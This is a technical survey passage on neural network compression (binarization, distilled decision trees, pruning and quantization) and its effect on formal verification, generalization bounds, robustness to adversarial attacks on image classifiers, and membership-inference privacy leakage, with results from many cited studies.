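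| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 96.4% / 97.5% | 77.6% / 59.6% | 0.12 s / 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 46.6% / 61.1% | 26.1% / 45.9% | 0.03 s / 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 35.0% / 42.8% | 22.6% / 19.8% | 0.18 s / 422 s |

Jia and Rinard describe the proven robustness of binarized and ordinary networks as comparable in most cases, which seems generous for the smaller changes on CIFAR-10. The binarized networks had higher proven robustness only with the large layout and the larger changes, where the verifier for ordinary networks ran out of time on 24% of the MNIST images and 5% of the CIFAR-10 images.

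Binarization also makes the proof apply to the network as it runs. Ordinary networks use floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation, and verifiers usually do not account for this rounding. Jia and Rinard point out that attackers can exploit the rounding errors to find adversarial examples for networks that an exact verifier has certified as robust.

One binarized CIFAR-10 network classified 22.8% of images correctly under a standard gradient attack, but exact verification showed that only 11.1% were robust.

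*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extends verification to networks that are only partly binarized. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) verifies a controller that helps aircraft avoid collisions.

### Control policies as decision trees

A controller takes a series of actions, each of which affects the next state. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and reward which action to take in each state, and the resulting rule is called a policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) distils such a network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in an action. States with the same test results get the same action, so the tree divides the states into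 a limited number of simple regions that a solver can check.

A tree trained only on the teacher's games never sees the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The method of Bastani and colleagues, VIPER, deals with this by repeating four steps:

1. Play several games with the current tree, or with the teacher in the first round.
2. Record what the teacher would have done in each state, and add this to the data.
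3. Draw a training set from the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the total reward the teacher expects from state s, and min Q(s, a) is what it would expect after first taking the worst action.
4. Train a new tree on this set.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best of the trees. The weighting in step 3 makes the tree use its limited size on states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. If the teacher expects a reward of 200, and the worst action would reduce this to 195 in one state and to 20 in another, the weights are 5 and 180. On the Atari game Pong, with the positions and speeds already extracted from the screen, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that achieved a perfect score. DAgger, an earlier method without the weighting, needed 7,967 nodes.

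Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a decision tree never loses a simplified version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. The screen is 20 units high, and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step. If every ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies again from there, so the game never ends. The tree had 31 nodes and had scored perfectly in 50 test games, but a solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. They fixed this in two ways, by adding a node to the tree and by lengthening the paddle slightly. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

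Their other proofs cover less:

- **Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart:** A tree with three nodes provably keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps (a test game lasts 200) and under a linear approximation of the physics.
- **Settling back to the upright position:** Neither the network nor its tree did this reliably, so Bastani and colleagues distilled a classical controller instead. The proof covers a small region around the upright position, again with approximate physics.
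- **Robustness on Atari Pong:** For five game states, they computed how far the state can change before the tree's action does, in under three seconds each. A verifier for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of these states with a comparable network, and failed to finish the fifth within an hour. They could not prove that the tree never loses, because they had no model of the game's physics.

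For a harder task, making a simulated cheetah run, the tree grew to 9,757 nodes and scored about 4% below the network. Bastani and colleagues report no proof for this tree.

### Bounds on the error with new data

The bound on generalization is easy to derive. For a single model chosen in advance, the chance that its error on n training examples is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2nt²). There are 2^b models that b bits can describe, so the chance that this happens to any of them is at most 2^b · e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

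true error ≤ training error + √[(b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

With a million training examples, a 100,000-bit model has a gap term of about 0.19. If it makes no mistakes on the training data, its true error is at most about 19%. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 million bits and has a gap term of 3.3. This bound is vacuous because an error rate can't be higher than 1. To get a gap term below 1, the model must take up fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example.

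The bound also requires researchers to choose the encoding before they see the training data. Otherwise they could assign a one-bit code to whatever network they ended up with.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, gave a reason why trained networks compress well. Noise they added to one layer faded as it passed through later layers, so each layer can tolerate some compression error. Their bounds were much tighter than earlier ones but still vacuous, according to Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. Zhou and colleagues pruned and quantized networks with existing methods and counted the bits needed to store the positions and values of the remaining weights. They also deducted bits for precision the network does not need, so the bound applies to a network with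 random noise in its weights.

This gave the first non-vacuous bound for a realistic network on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The bound limits the error to 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, replaced pruning with a different way of saving bits. They write the weights as

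θ = θ₀ + P·w

where the starting weights θ₀ and the matrix P are random and don't depend on the data. Training changes only w, a much shorter list of numbers, which they then quantize. Suppose w has 5,000 numbers, rounded to seven levels, and takes an average of 2 bits per number. By their formula, the model takes up 10,205 bits including the list of levels. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the simple bound above gives a gap of about 0.27, even if the full network has millions of weights.

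A tighter version of the bound limited the error to 11.6% on MNIST, compared with 46% for Zhou and colleagues, and to 58.2% on CIFAR-10, where the earlier bound was 100%. The ImageNet bound improved only to 93.5%. Using part of the training data to decide which models get short codes gave much lower bounds, such as 40.9% for ImageNet. The researchers consider these less informative, because training on that part of the data and testing on the rest gives about as good a bound.

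*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to language models with over 800 million weights, and the bounds improved as the models grew. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), however, these bounds were non-vacuous only for heavily compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text. The 2023 bounds treated each document as one example, which was part of the problem. The 2024 paper treats each token as an example instead and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights.

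The simple formula shows why this helps. At 2 bits per weight, a model of that size has 140 billion bits and would need about 49 billion examples to bring the gap below 1. Training sets can have trillions of tokens but far fewer documents. The formula does not strictly apply to tokens, though, because it assumes independent examples and the tokens in a document depend on each other.

### If the original network stays in use

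All these proofs are about the compressed model. If people use that model, the proof applies to it, and the drawback is whatever accuracy was lost in compression. A proof about a distilled tree holds even if the tree works differently from the original network, whereas using the tree to explain the network requires both to work in the same way.

But a proof about the compressed copy does not apply to the original. In the simplified Pong game, the tree had a flaw that the network did not, and Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had other flaws.

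A proof that the two models always give the same output would close this gap. The encoding by Narodytska and colleagues can test whether two binarized networks are equivalent, but the original is usually not binarized. Lossy compression is also likely to change the output for some inputs.

Generalization bounds proved through compression can sometimes be extended to the original network. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the compressed network, but *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) and *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) derive bounds for the original. The 2021 paper extends the bounds of Arora and colleagues, which were already vacuous, so the extension alone is unlikely to give a useful bound.

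Testing the original network on new data is a much easier way to bound its error. With 10,000 new test images, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence, for a network of any size. Compression bounds are therefore more useful for explaining why large networks generalize than for guaranteeing that they do. Some evidence supports this explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that networks that overfit more take more bits to describe, and Lotfi and colleagues found that networks compress less well when the pixels in the training images are shuffled.

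## Compression as a defence against adversarial examples

Most researchers who have proposed compression as a defence against adversarial examples have tested it with attacks, because exact verification works only for small networks. In early tests, defensive distillation and several kinds of quantization and pruning made networks much harder to fool. Most of that robustness disappeared when other researchers adapted the attacks to these defences. The methods that have held up better get their robustness from adversarial training and use compression to keep it in a smaller network.

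### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used distillation without making the network smaller. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, and both train at a high temperature:

1. Train a network on labelled images at temperature T.
2. Run it on the training images again, still at temperature T, and record the probabilities.
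3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities at temperature T.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

They hoped that learning from probabilities instead of labels would produce a smoother network. They also calculated how fast each probability qᵢ changes with each pixel xⱼ:

∂qᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · qᵢ · Σₗ qₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

For the same scores z, a higher T makes this slope smaller. Papernot and colleagues expected the network to stay less sensitive after T returned to 1, because the weights would not change. They wrote that this needed further analysis.

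Their main test used an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. It repeatedly picks the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class, and the attempt fails if changing 112 pixels, or 14% of an MNIST image, is not enough. They tried to make each network misclassify each of 100 images as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network.

| Temperature in training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
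|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.1% |

At T = 100, about 4 of the 900 attempts on digits succeeded. Distillation lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most about 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, soon reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction given by the gradient.

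Distillation reduced the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which looks suspicious in hindsight. If a network's output changed that slowly everywhere, it would give practically the same answer for every image. The output must therefore be almost flat around the test images and very steep somewhere between them, and an attacker only needs to know which direction to change an image in.

### Why the gradients vanished

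The calculation above holds the scores fixed, but training changes them. For the earlier photograph of a BMW, an ordinary network gives scores of 8 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. Training at T = 100 divides the scores by 100 before they become probabilities, so a network has to learn scores of 800, 400 and 0 to produce the same probabilities.

At T = 1, these scores are no longer divided, and the probability of a garbage truck falls from 1.8% to e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive number a computer can store in 32 bits is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so it rounds the probability to zero. The slope of a probability q with respect to its score is q(1 − q), which is 0.018 for the ordinary network and rounds to zero for the distilled one. An attack that follows this slope can't make progress.

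But the adversarial examples may be just as close to the original images as before. In the ordinary network, the garbage truck's score has to gain 4 points on the BMW's. In the distilled network it has to gain 400, but the same change to a pixel moves the scores about 100 times as far.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed that the scores grow. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. They then repaired the attack by dividing the scores by T before computing the gradient, which restores the gradient without changing which class has the highest score. With two smaller adjustments, the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, but Carlini and Wagner had tuned it for distilled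 ones, so this doesn't mean that distillation weakened the network.

One version of the original pixel attack used the scores in place of the probabilities, but it failed too, because it treated all changes in the scores as equally important. It would reject a pixel that raised the target's score by 10 if the pixel also raised the least likely class's score by 15, even though that class would still have almost no chance of winning. Distillation makes the scores larger and this mistake more serious.

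In a second paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed three stronger attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change. The attack for Euclidean distance looks for the change δ that minimizes

size of δ + c · max( highest score of any other class − score of the target, −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. The second raises the target's score until it exceeds all the others by κ, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The formula contains no probabilities, so saturation does not affect it. All three attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The table gives the average change they needed for a randomly chosen target class, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

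| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That conclusion is slightly too strong for CIFAR-10, where two of the distances nearly doubled, but a change of 0.023 is only about 6 of 255 brightness levels, and people would hardly notice it. They also varied the temperature T from 1 to 100 on MNIST. The old attack failed more often as T rose, as the original paper reported, but the distance the new attack needed had almost no correlation with T (−0.05).

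Attackers can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an image made to fool one network also fools another. When Carlini and Wagner set κ to 40, so that the images fooled an ordinary network by a wide margin, nearly all of them also fooled the distilled one. A κ of 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks.

Saturation does not fully explain why FGSM fails on distilled networks, because the attack still fails after the attacker divides the scores by T. Carlini and Wagner say they do not know why. The defence is still ineffective, since stronger attacks succeed.

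Distillation may also have addressed the wrong cause. Its inventors wanted to reduce overfitting, on the theory that adversarial examples are blind spots between the training images. Another theory is that networks behave almost linearly near each image, so many tiny changes to the pixels add up to a large change in the output. If so, a network that overfits less would still have adversarial examples.

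*A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that the inventors later revised the method to avoid gradient masking. It also cites a test on a text-processing network in which distillation made little or no difference to robustness.

### Rounding the activations

Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that quantization usually made networks more vulnerable to attack, although it seems a more direct defence than distillation. They rounded the activations of a CIFAR-10 network and attacked it with FGSM, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 brightness levels. The last row shows their own method.

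| Bits per activation | 32 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 84.9% | 42.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 39.3% | 30.2% | 19.0% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| Under attack, with Lin's method | 49.1% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% |

With five bits, the network was as accurate as before on ordinary images but 9 percentage points less accurate under attack, a loss that testing on ordinary images alone would not have revealed.

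Lin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change when it reaches the rounding step. Rounding erases a change if the altered value still rounds to the same number, and enlarges it if the value rounds to the next one. In the first layer, 3-bit rounding brought the altered and original images closer together when the attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3 levels, and pushed them further apart for larger changes. Later layers enlarge the change. If each of 20 layers multiplies it by 1.2, it ends up 38 times as large.

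Their remedy is to limit this stretching. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs, and a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. To keep each one near 1, they added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = classification loss + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

W is a layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Such a matrix does not stretch the vectors it multiplies.

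With β = 0.001, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 49.1% without rounding. Rounding then added at most 2.7 points, once the changes were small enough for it to remove.

FGSM is a weak attack because it takes only one step. Lin and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, and adversarial images made using another network. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 levels.

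| Training | FGSM | PGD | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 1% | 64% |
| Ordinary, with Lin's method | 53% | 4% | 50% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 46% | 44% | 83% |
| Adversarial, with PGD and Lin's method | 53% | 50% | 86% |

Without adversarial training, the method raised accuracy under PGD only from 1% to 4%. It also lowered accuracy on transferred PGD images from 64% to 50%, although Lin and colleagues say it consistently improves robustness to transferred attacks. With adversarial training, it added a useful 6 points under PGD. All these tests combine one-bit activations with the penalty, so they don't show whether rounding contributed anything.

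Rounding the colours of the image itself did not help much either. Lin and colleagues reduced the colours to 5 bits and smoothed the image slightly, which raised accuracy under PGD from 1% to 2%. With 5 bits, adjacent colour values are about 8 brightness levels apart, so an attacker who can change a pixel by 8 levels can almost always push it to the next value.

### A sign of masking

Some forms of quantization have looked much better than this. One method passes each activation through the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out towards −1 and 1, before rounding it. Lin and colleagues reproduced this method with 2-bit activations and adversarial training. They attacked each network directly with PGD and with adversarial images generated using a separate network.

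| Network | No attack | Direct attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| Tanh, 2 bits | 81.6% | 71.0% | 61.6% |
| Clipped at 0 and 6, 2 bits | 79.0% | 48.9% | 59.4% |

The tanh network is 20 points more accurate than the full-precision network under direct attack, but less accurate under transferred attack. Its own accuracy is also higher under direct attack than under transferred attack. An attacker with full access to a network can do everything an outsider can, so a direct attack should work at least as well as a transferred one. If it works less well, the gradients it uses are probably misleading. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but only 0.0002 at an input of 5, so the gradient almost vanishes for large inputs. The network that clips its activations instead of using tanh did not show this sign of misleading gradients, and it was slightly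 less robust than the full-precision network.

### Attacks that do without the true gradient

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) compared five attacks on the same networks. Three use the network's gradients: FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, and Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack. The other two estimate gradients from the network's outputs. ZOO (zeroth order optimization) slightly raises and then lowers one pixel's value and compares the outputs. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) changes all the pixels at once in random directions. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

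| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 79% | 87% |
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% | 19% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% | 6% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% | 83% |

The fully one-bit network seems very robust against FGSM and BIM, but two other attacks reduce its accuracy to 16% or less. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which reduces it to 11%, has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so that result isn't strictly comparable with the rest. However, its successful changes were smaller than BIM's, with a Euclidean distance of 0.78 compared with 1.01. Rounding only the weights made no real difference under any attack.

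The earlier one-input cat classifier illustrates why ZOO fails on networks with rounded activations. At an input of 0.30, ZOO might compare 0.31 with 0.29. Both round to 0.5, so the estimated slope is zero. At 0.255, it would compare 0.265 with 0.245, which round to 0.5 and 0, so the estimate jumps to 25. Comparing points further apart, such as 0.40 and 0.20, gives a moderate slope in the right direction. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that SPSA succeeds more often because its estimate copes better with such irregular functions. Rounding can therefore make a gradient-free attack fail too, and a defender who tried only ZOO would have concluded that the 2-bit network was the most robust.

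Under the SPSA attack, the one-bit network still had an accuracy of 16%, and 40% on house numbers. This is probably not real robustness, since Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced its accuracy on house numbers to 6%.

Bernhard and colleagues found that adversarial examples often failed to transfer between networks with different numbers of bits, apparently because rounding erased some changes and the networks' gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions. They built a defence from five networks with different precisions, which gives an answer only when at least four of them agree (all five for house numbers). It answered 87% of ordinary images. When they used Carlini and Wagner's method to attack the full-precision network and gave the resulting images to the defence, it rejected or correctly classified 60% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on house numbers. But they acknowledge that the defence is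 useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the model. Because adversarial examples transfer poorly, a quantized network's resistance to transferred attacks is also weak evidence that it is robust.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, traced the apparent robustness of binary networks to saturated outputs. They ran PGD from 20 random starting points on CIFAR-10 images. The attack reduced the accuracy of full-precision networks to 0%, while networks with one-bit weights kept 18% or 38%, depending on the architecture, and a network with one-bit weights and activations kept 59%. But adversarial images transferred from another network were more effective than the direct attack, and giving PGD more steps did not help, both of which suggest gradient masking.

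They fixed the attack by multiplying all the scores by a positive number β before computing the gradient, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The gradient then has the form

gradient = −(y − p) · β · J

where y is the correct label as a list of zeros and a one, p is the list of probabilities, and J contains the slopes of the original scores with respect to the pixels. If β is too large, p equals y and the first factor vanishes. If β is zero, the second does. Suppose there are two classes and the right one leads by 50 points. Its probability rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient is zero. With β = 0.05, the lead shrinks to 2.5 and the probability to 92.4%, so the error y − p is 0.076. The final gradient is still small, but this form of PGD uses only its sign.

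Gupta and Ajanthan give two ways to choose β. The first sets β to the inverse of J's average singular value, a measure of how much J typically stretches a change, and then adjusts β if the network is still too certain. The second picks the β that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image. With either method, PGD succeeded nearly 100% of the time on binary networks. The fix is the same as for defensive distillation, except that the attacker has to estimate the scale instead of taking it from the training temperature.

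### Pruning weights and activations

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, found that moderately pruned networks were more robust than dense ones, while very sparse networks were less robust. The earlier unit with six weights shows how this can happen. When every input is 1, its sum is 0.14 and the absolute values of its weights total 2.34, so an attacker has to change each input by 0.060 to make the sum negative. Removing the two smallest weights raises the sum to 0.15 and lowers the total to 2.25, so the required change rises to 0.067. Removing a third weight makes the sum negative without any attack.

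Pruning half of the weights here lowers the attacker's influence by only 17%, because magnitude pruning removes the weights that matter least to both the network and the attacker.

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) prunes activations at random each time the network runs. Larger activations are more likely to survive, and the network scales up the survivors so that each activation's average stays the same. An activation that survives 40% of the time, for example, is multiplied by 2.5. The method needs no retraining. The gradient also differs on every run, so an attack that computes it only once is less effective.

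Athalye and colleagues defeated the method by averaging the gradient over several runs at each step. Because the scaling keeps the average activations the same, the averaged gradient gives the attack a reliable direction. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

Later methods start from a network that is already robust and try not to lose this robustness in pruning. HYDRA, by Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), begins with adversarial training. It then freezes the weights and gives each one an importance score, which it trains to minimize

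average over images of the worst loss for any allowed change

with only the k highest-scoring weights switched on. Finally, it trains the remaining weights further, again on altered images. A small weight can survive if removing it would help an attacker, whereas magnitude pruning would delete it. Sehwag and colleagues report better accuracy, with and without an attack, than from magnitude pruning at the same sparsity.

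Many such methods exist, but their original tests are hard to compare because they used different networks, sparsities and attacks. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2025) retested the methods under a common protocol with stronger attacks. They concluded that weak attacks in earlier evaluations could make networks look more robust than they were.

### Learning from a robust teacher

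Distillation can transfer robustness if the teacher has it. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, start with a large teacher that has already had adversarial training. At each step, they find a change δ that fools the student, and then train the student to minimize

α · T² · difference(student on x + δ, teacher on x) + (1 − α) · loss(student on x, true label)

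The first term, weighted by α, trains the student to match its probabilities for the altered image to the teacher's probabilities for the original. Defensive distillation trains both networks only on unaltered images, and its teacher is as easy to fool as any other network.

The students were more robust than networks of the same architecture that were adversarially trained without a teacher. Goldblum and colleagues also tried ordinary distillation on clean images alone. This gave students much of the teacher's robustness with some robust teachers but not others, and students of ordinary teachers were not robust. The method is therefore useful for fitting robustness into a smaller network, but the teacher still has to go through adversarial training.

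### Why studies contradict each other

Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed the evidence on pruning and quantization and found contradictory results. Some studies report that making a network smaller makes it more robust, which is puzzling because larger networks tend to be more robust.

In a clear example from the quantization results above, Lin et al. and Bernhard et al. both used FGSM to attack networks with one-bit activations on CIFAR-10, changing pixels by about 8 levels. Accuracy under attack fell from 39% at full precision to 9% with quantization in the first study, but rose from 12% to 66% in the second. However, Lin's quantized network kept its weights at full precision and was only 42% accurate without an attack, while Bernhard's also had one-bit weights and was 79% accurate. The architectures and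 training methods also differed. The second study's FGSM results alone would have looked like good evidence that quantization protects networks.

The training method can affect measured robustness even when the compression is nominally the same. Networks with one-bit weights showed no extra robustness in Bernhard's tests, but kept up to 38% accuracy under PGD in Gupta and Ajanthan's tests before the researchers fixed the attack. The two studies trained these weights differently, and one method may have produced larger scores and therefore more masking.

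The benefit of Lin's method also depends on the starting network. Under PGD, the method raises accuracy from 1% to 4% for an ordinary network and from 44% to 50% for an adversarially trained one, so it seems nearly worthless for the first and fairly good for the second. Some researchers also use "robustness" for resistance to blur, noise and other natural corruption that is not designed to cause errors. A compressed network may do well on one kind of robustness and badly on the other.

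## Compression as protection against membership inference

A model can reveal who is in its training data because it responds differently to records it was trained on than to new ones. Compression might reduce this difference, since a smaller model has less room to memorize individual records. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers. Quantization to 4 or 8 bits and moderate pruning usually leave most of the leakage. Much coarser quantization and some forms of distillation reduce it, at least on average, but publishing a compressed copy alongside the original can make the leakage far worse.

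### How the attacks work

*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning* (Yuan and Zhang, 2022) defines the confidence gap as a model's average confidence in the correct class on its training records minus the same average on new records. The simplest attack classifies a record as a training record whenever the model's confidence in the correct class is above a threshold.

To choose the threshold, the attacker trains shadow models on similar data to imitate the target. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can pick the threshold that best separates those records from the others. If the target is pruned, the attacker prunes the shadow models too.

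Shadow models can also provide examples for training a classifier. SAMIA, which Yuan and Zhang designed for pruned models, is a small neural network that takes as input the target's probabilities, the record's true class, and a measure of how much the probabilities change when the attacker adds random noise to the record. Because the class is an input, SAMIA can learn a different threshold for each class.

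But records within a class also differ. A model may be very confident about a typical photograph of a cat whether or not it trained on that photograph. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) allows for this by training many shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without. It fits a normal distribution to the losses in each half and computes

Λ = (density of the target's loss among models trained with the record) / (density among models trained without it)

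Suppose the target's loss is 0.1 on each of two records, and the losses of shadow models have a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Record | Average loss if trained with it | Average loss if trained without it | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Unusual | 0.2 | 1.0 | 85 |

A single threshold would treat the two records the same, but the ratio shows that the low loss is strong evidence of membership only for the unusual record. RMIA, a related attack that needs less compute, compares the target model's output on the record with its outputs on other, randomly chosen records.

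### What average accuracy hides

Researchers often test an attack on equal numbers of members and non-members and report its accuracy:

attack accuracy = ½ · (share of members flagged + share of non-members not flagged)

If half the records an attacker tests were in the training data, guessing which ones were gives 50% accuracy. Suppose a model classifies all its training records correctly and 70% of new ones. An attacker who flags every correctly classified record as a member of the training data is 65% accurate, but also flags 70% of the non-members, so a flag is weak evidence that any one person's record was used. Another attacker might flag 10% of the members and no non-members. This attack is only 55% accurate, but everyone it flags is certain to be a member.

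In *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Li and Wang, 2026), the attacks SAMIA and RMIA both had an accuracy of 87.1% against one uncompressed image classifier. But when they could wrongly flag only 1% of non-members, SAMIA found 2.2% of the members and RMIA found 51.8%. A defence tested only with SAMIA might therefore look safe by this stricter measure and still expose half of the training set.

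### Quantization

Fu and colleagues ran eight attacks on networks quantized with six methods, at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits. Six of the attacks use only the model's outputs, and the other two also use its internal values. Quantizing to 8 bits had almost no effect. The table shows results at 4 bits for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Quantization method | SAMIA accuracy | RMIA accuracy | Members RMIA finds at 1% false positives |
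|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 87.1% | 51.8% |
| PyTorch-Quant | 81.7% | 82.5% | 42.6% |
| AdaRound | 81.9% | 82.6% | 44.3% |
| QDrop | 82.1% | 81.4% | 46.8% |
| HAWQ | 85.6% | 87.0% | 50.1% |
| PACT | 86.3% | 86.0% | 50.7% |
| BSQ | 69.3% | 70.2% | 18.4% |

PyTorch-Quant, AdaRound and QDrop quantize a network after training. HAWQ and PACT continue training the network while quantizing it. They reduced membership leakage the least, perhaps because the network could relearn details of the same images. This can't be the full explanation, because BSQ also involves training but reduced leakage much more. On Texas hospital records, none of the six methods lowered the SAMIA attack's accuracy by more than 3 percentage points from 72.9%.

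At 2 bits, the attacks did little better than chance against most of the ResNet-18 networks. But with QDrop and HAWQ, ResNet-18's accuracy on its training images fell to about 1%, which is what random guessing gives with 100 classes. A network that can no longer recognize its training images reveals little about which images it was trained on, but it is also useless as a classifier.

The exception at 4 bits was MobileNetV2, a compact network, trained on the ten-class photograph set CINIC-10. Quantization reduced the SAMIA attack's accuracy from 77.8% to between 53.3% and 65.5%, depending on the method. Fu and colleagues found that rounding made the network's outputs on members and non-members much more alike, whereas ResNet-18's outputs on the two groups remained well separated. With most methods, rounding also reduced MobileNetV2's own accuracy more than ResNet-18's.

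Even this protection looks weaker by the stricter measure. At a 1% false positive rate, where guessing would find 1% of the training images, the RMIA attack found 7.8% of MobileNetV2's before quantization and between 4.4% and 6.6% after it.

Fu and colleagues also quantized networks that already had a defence, such as differential privacy or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Rounding to 4 bits lowered attack accuracy by at most about another 3 points and made the networks less accurate.

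### Rounding only the weights

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Bits for Privacy*, report better protection with coarse rounding. They ran LiRA with 64 shadow models and measured the share of members it found at a 0.1% false positive rate. On CIFAR-100, LiRA found about 38% of members at full precision, 22% after AdaRound reduced the weights to 2 bits, and 0.3% with three possible values per weight (1.58 bits).

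The three-valued network classified 62.4% of test images correctly, compared with 70.2% at full precision, a moderate loss of accuracy for a large reduction in leakage. Aubinais and colleagues found a similar result with three-valued weights on molecular data.

The two studies' results for 2-bit networks seem to conflict because Fu and colleagues rounded both weights and activations, which ruined many networks, while Zhang and colleagues rounded only the weights. With BRECQ, another method for rounding finished networks, Zhang and colleagues' 2-bit networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on all three datasets but still leaked membership information.

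Using more bits in the last layer can recover some of the accuracy lost to quantization. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, AdaRound's three-valued network was about 26 percentage points less accurate than the full-precision network. With 8 bits in the last layer, it was 5.6 points less accurate. The extra bits made the network leak more membership information, but it still leaked less than a network with 2-bit weights throughout and was more accurate.

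There are several reasons not to rely on these results as a guarantee:

- **The outcome varies between runs.** Zhang and colleagues quantized CIFAR-100 networks to 1.58 bits 100 times. With BRECQ, the results fell into two groups, one of which leaked much more. An owner who quantizes a model once can't tell from the bit width which group it belongs to.
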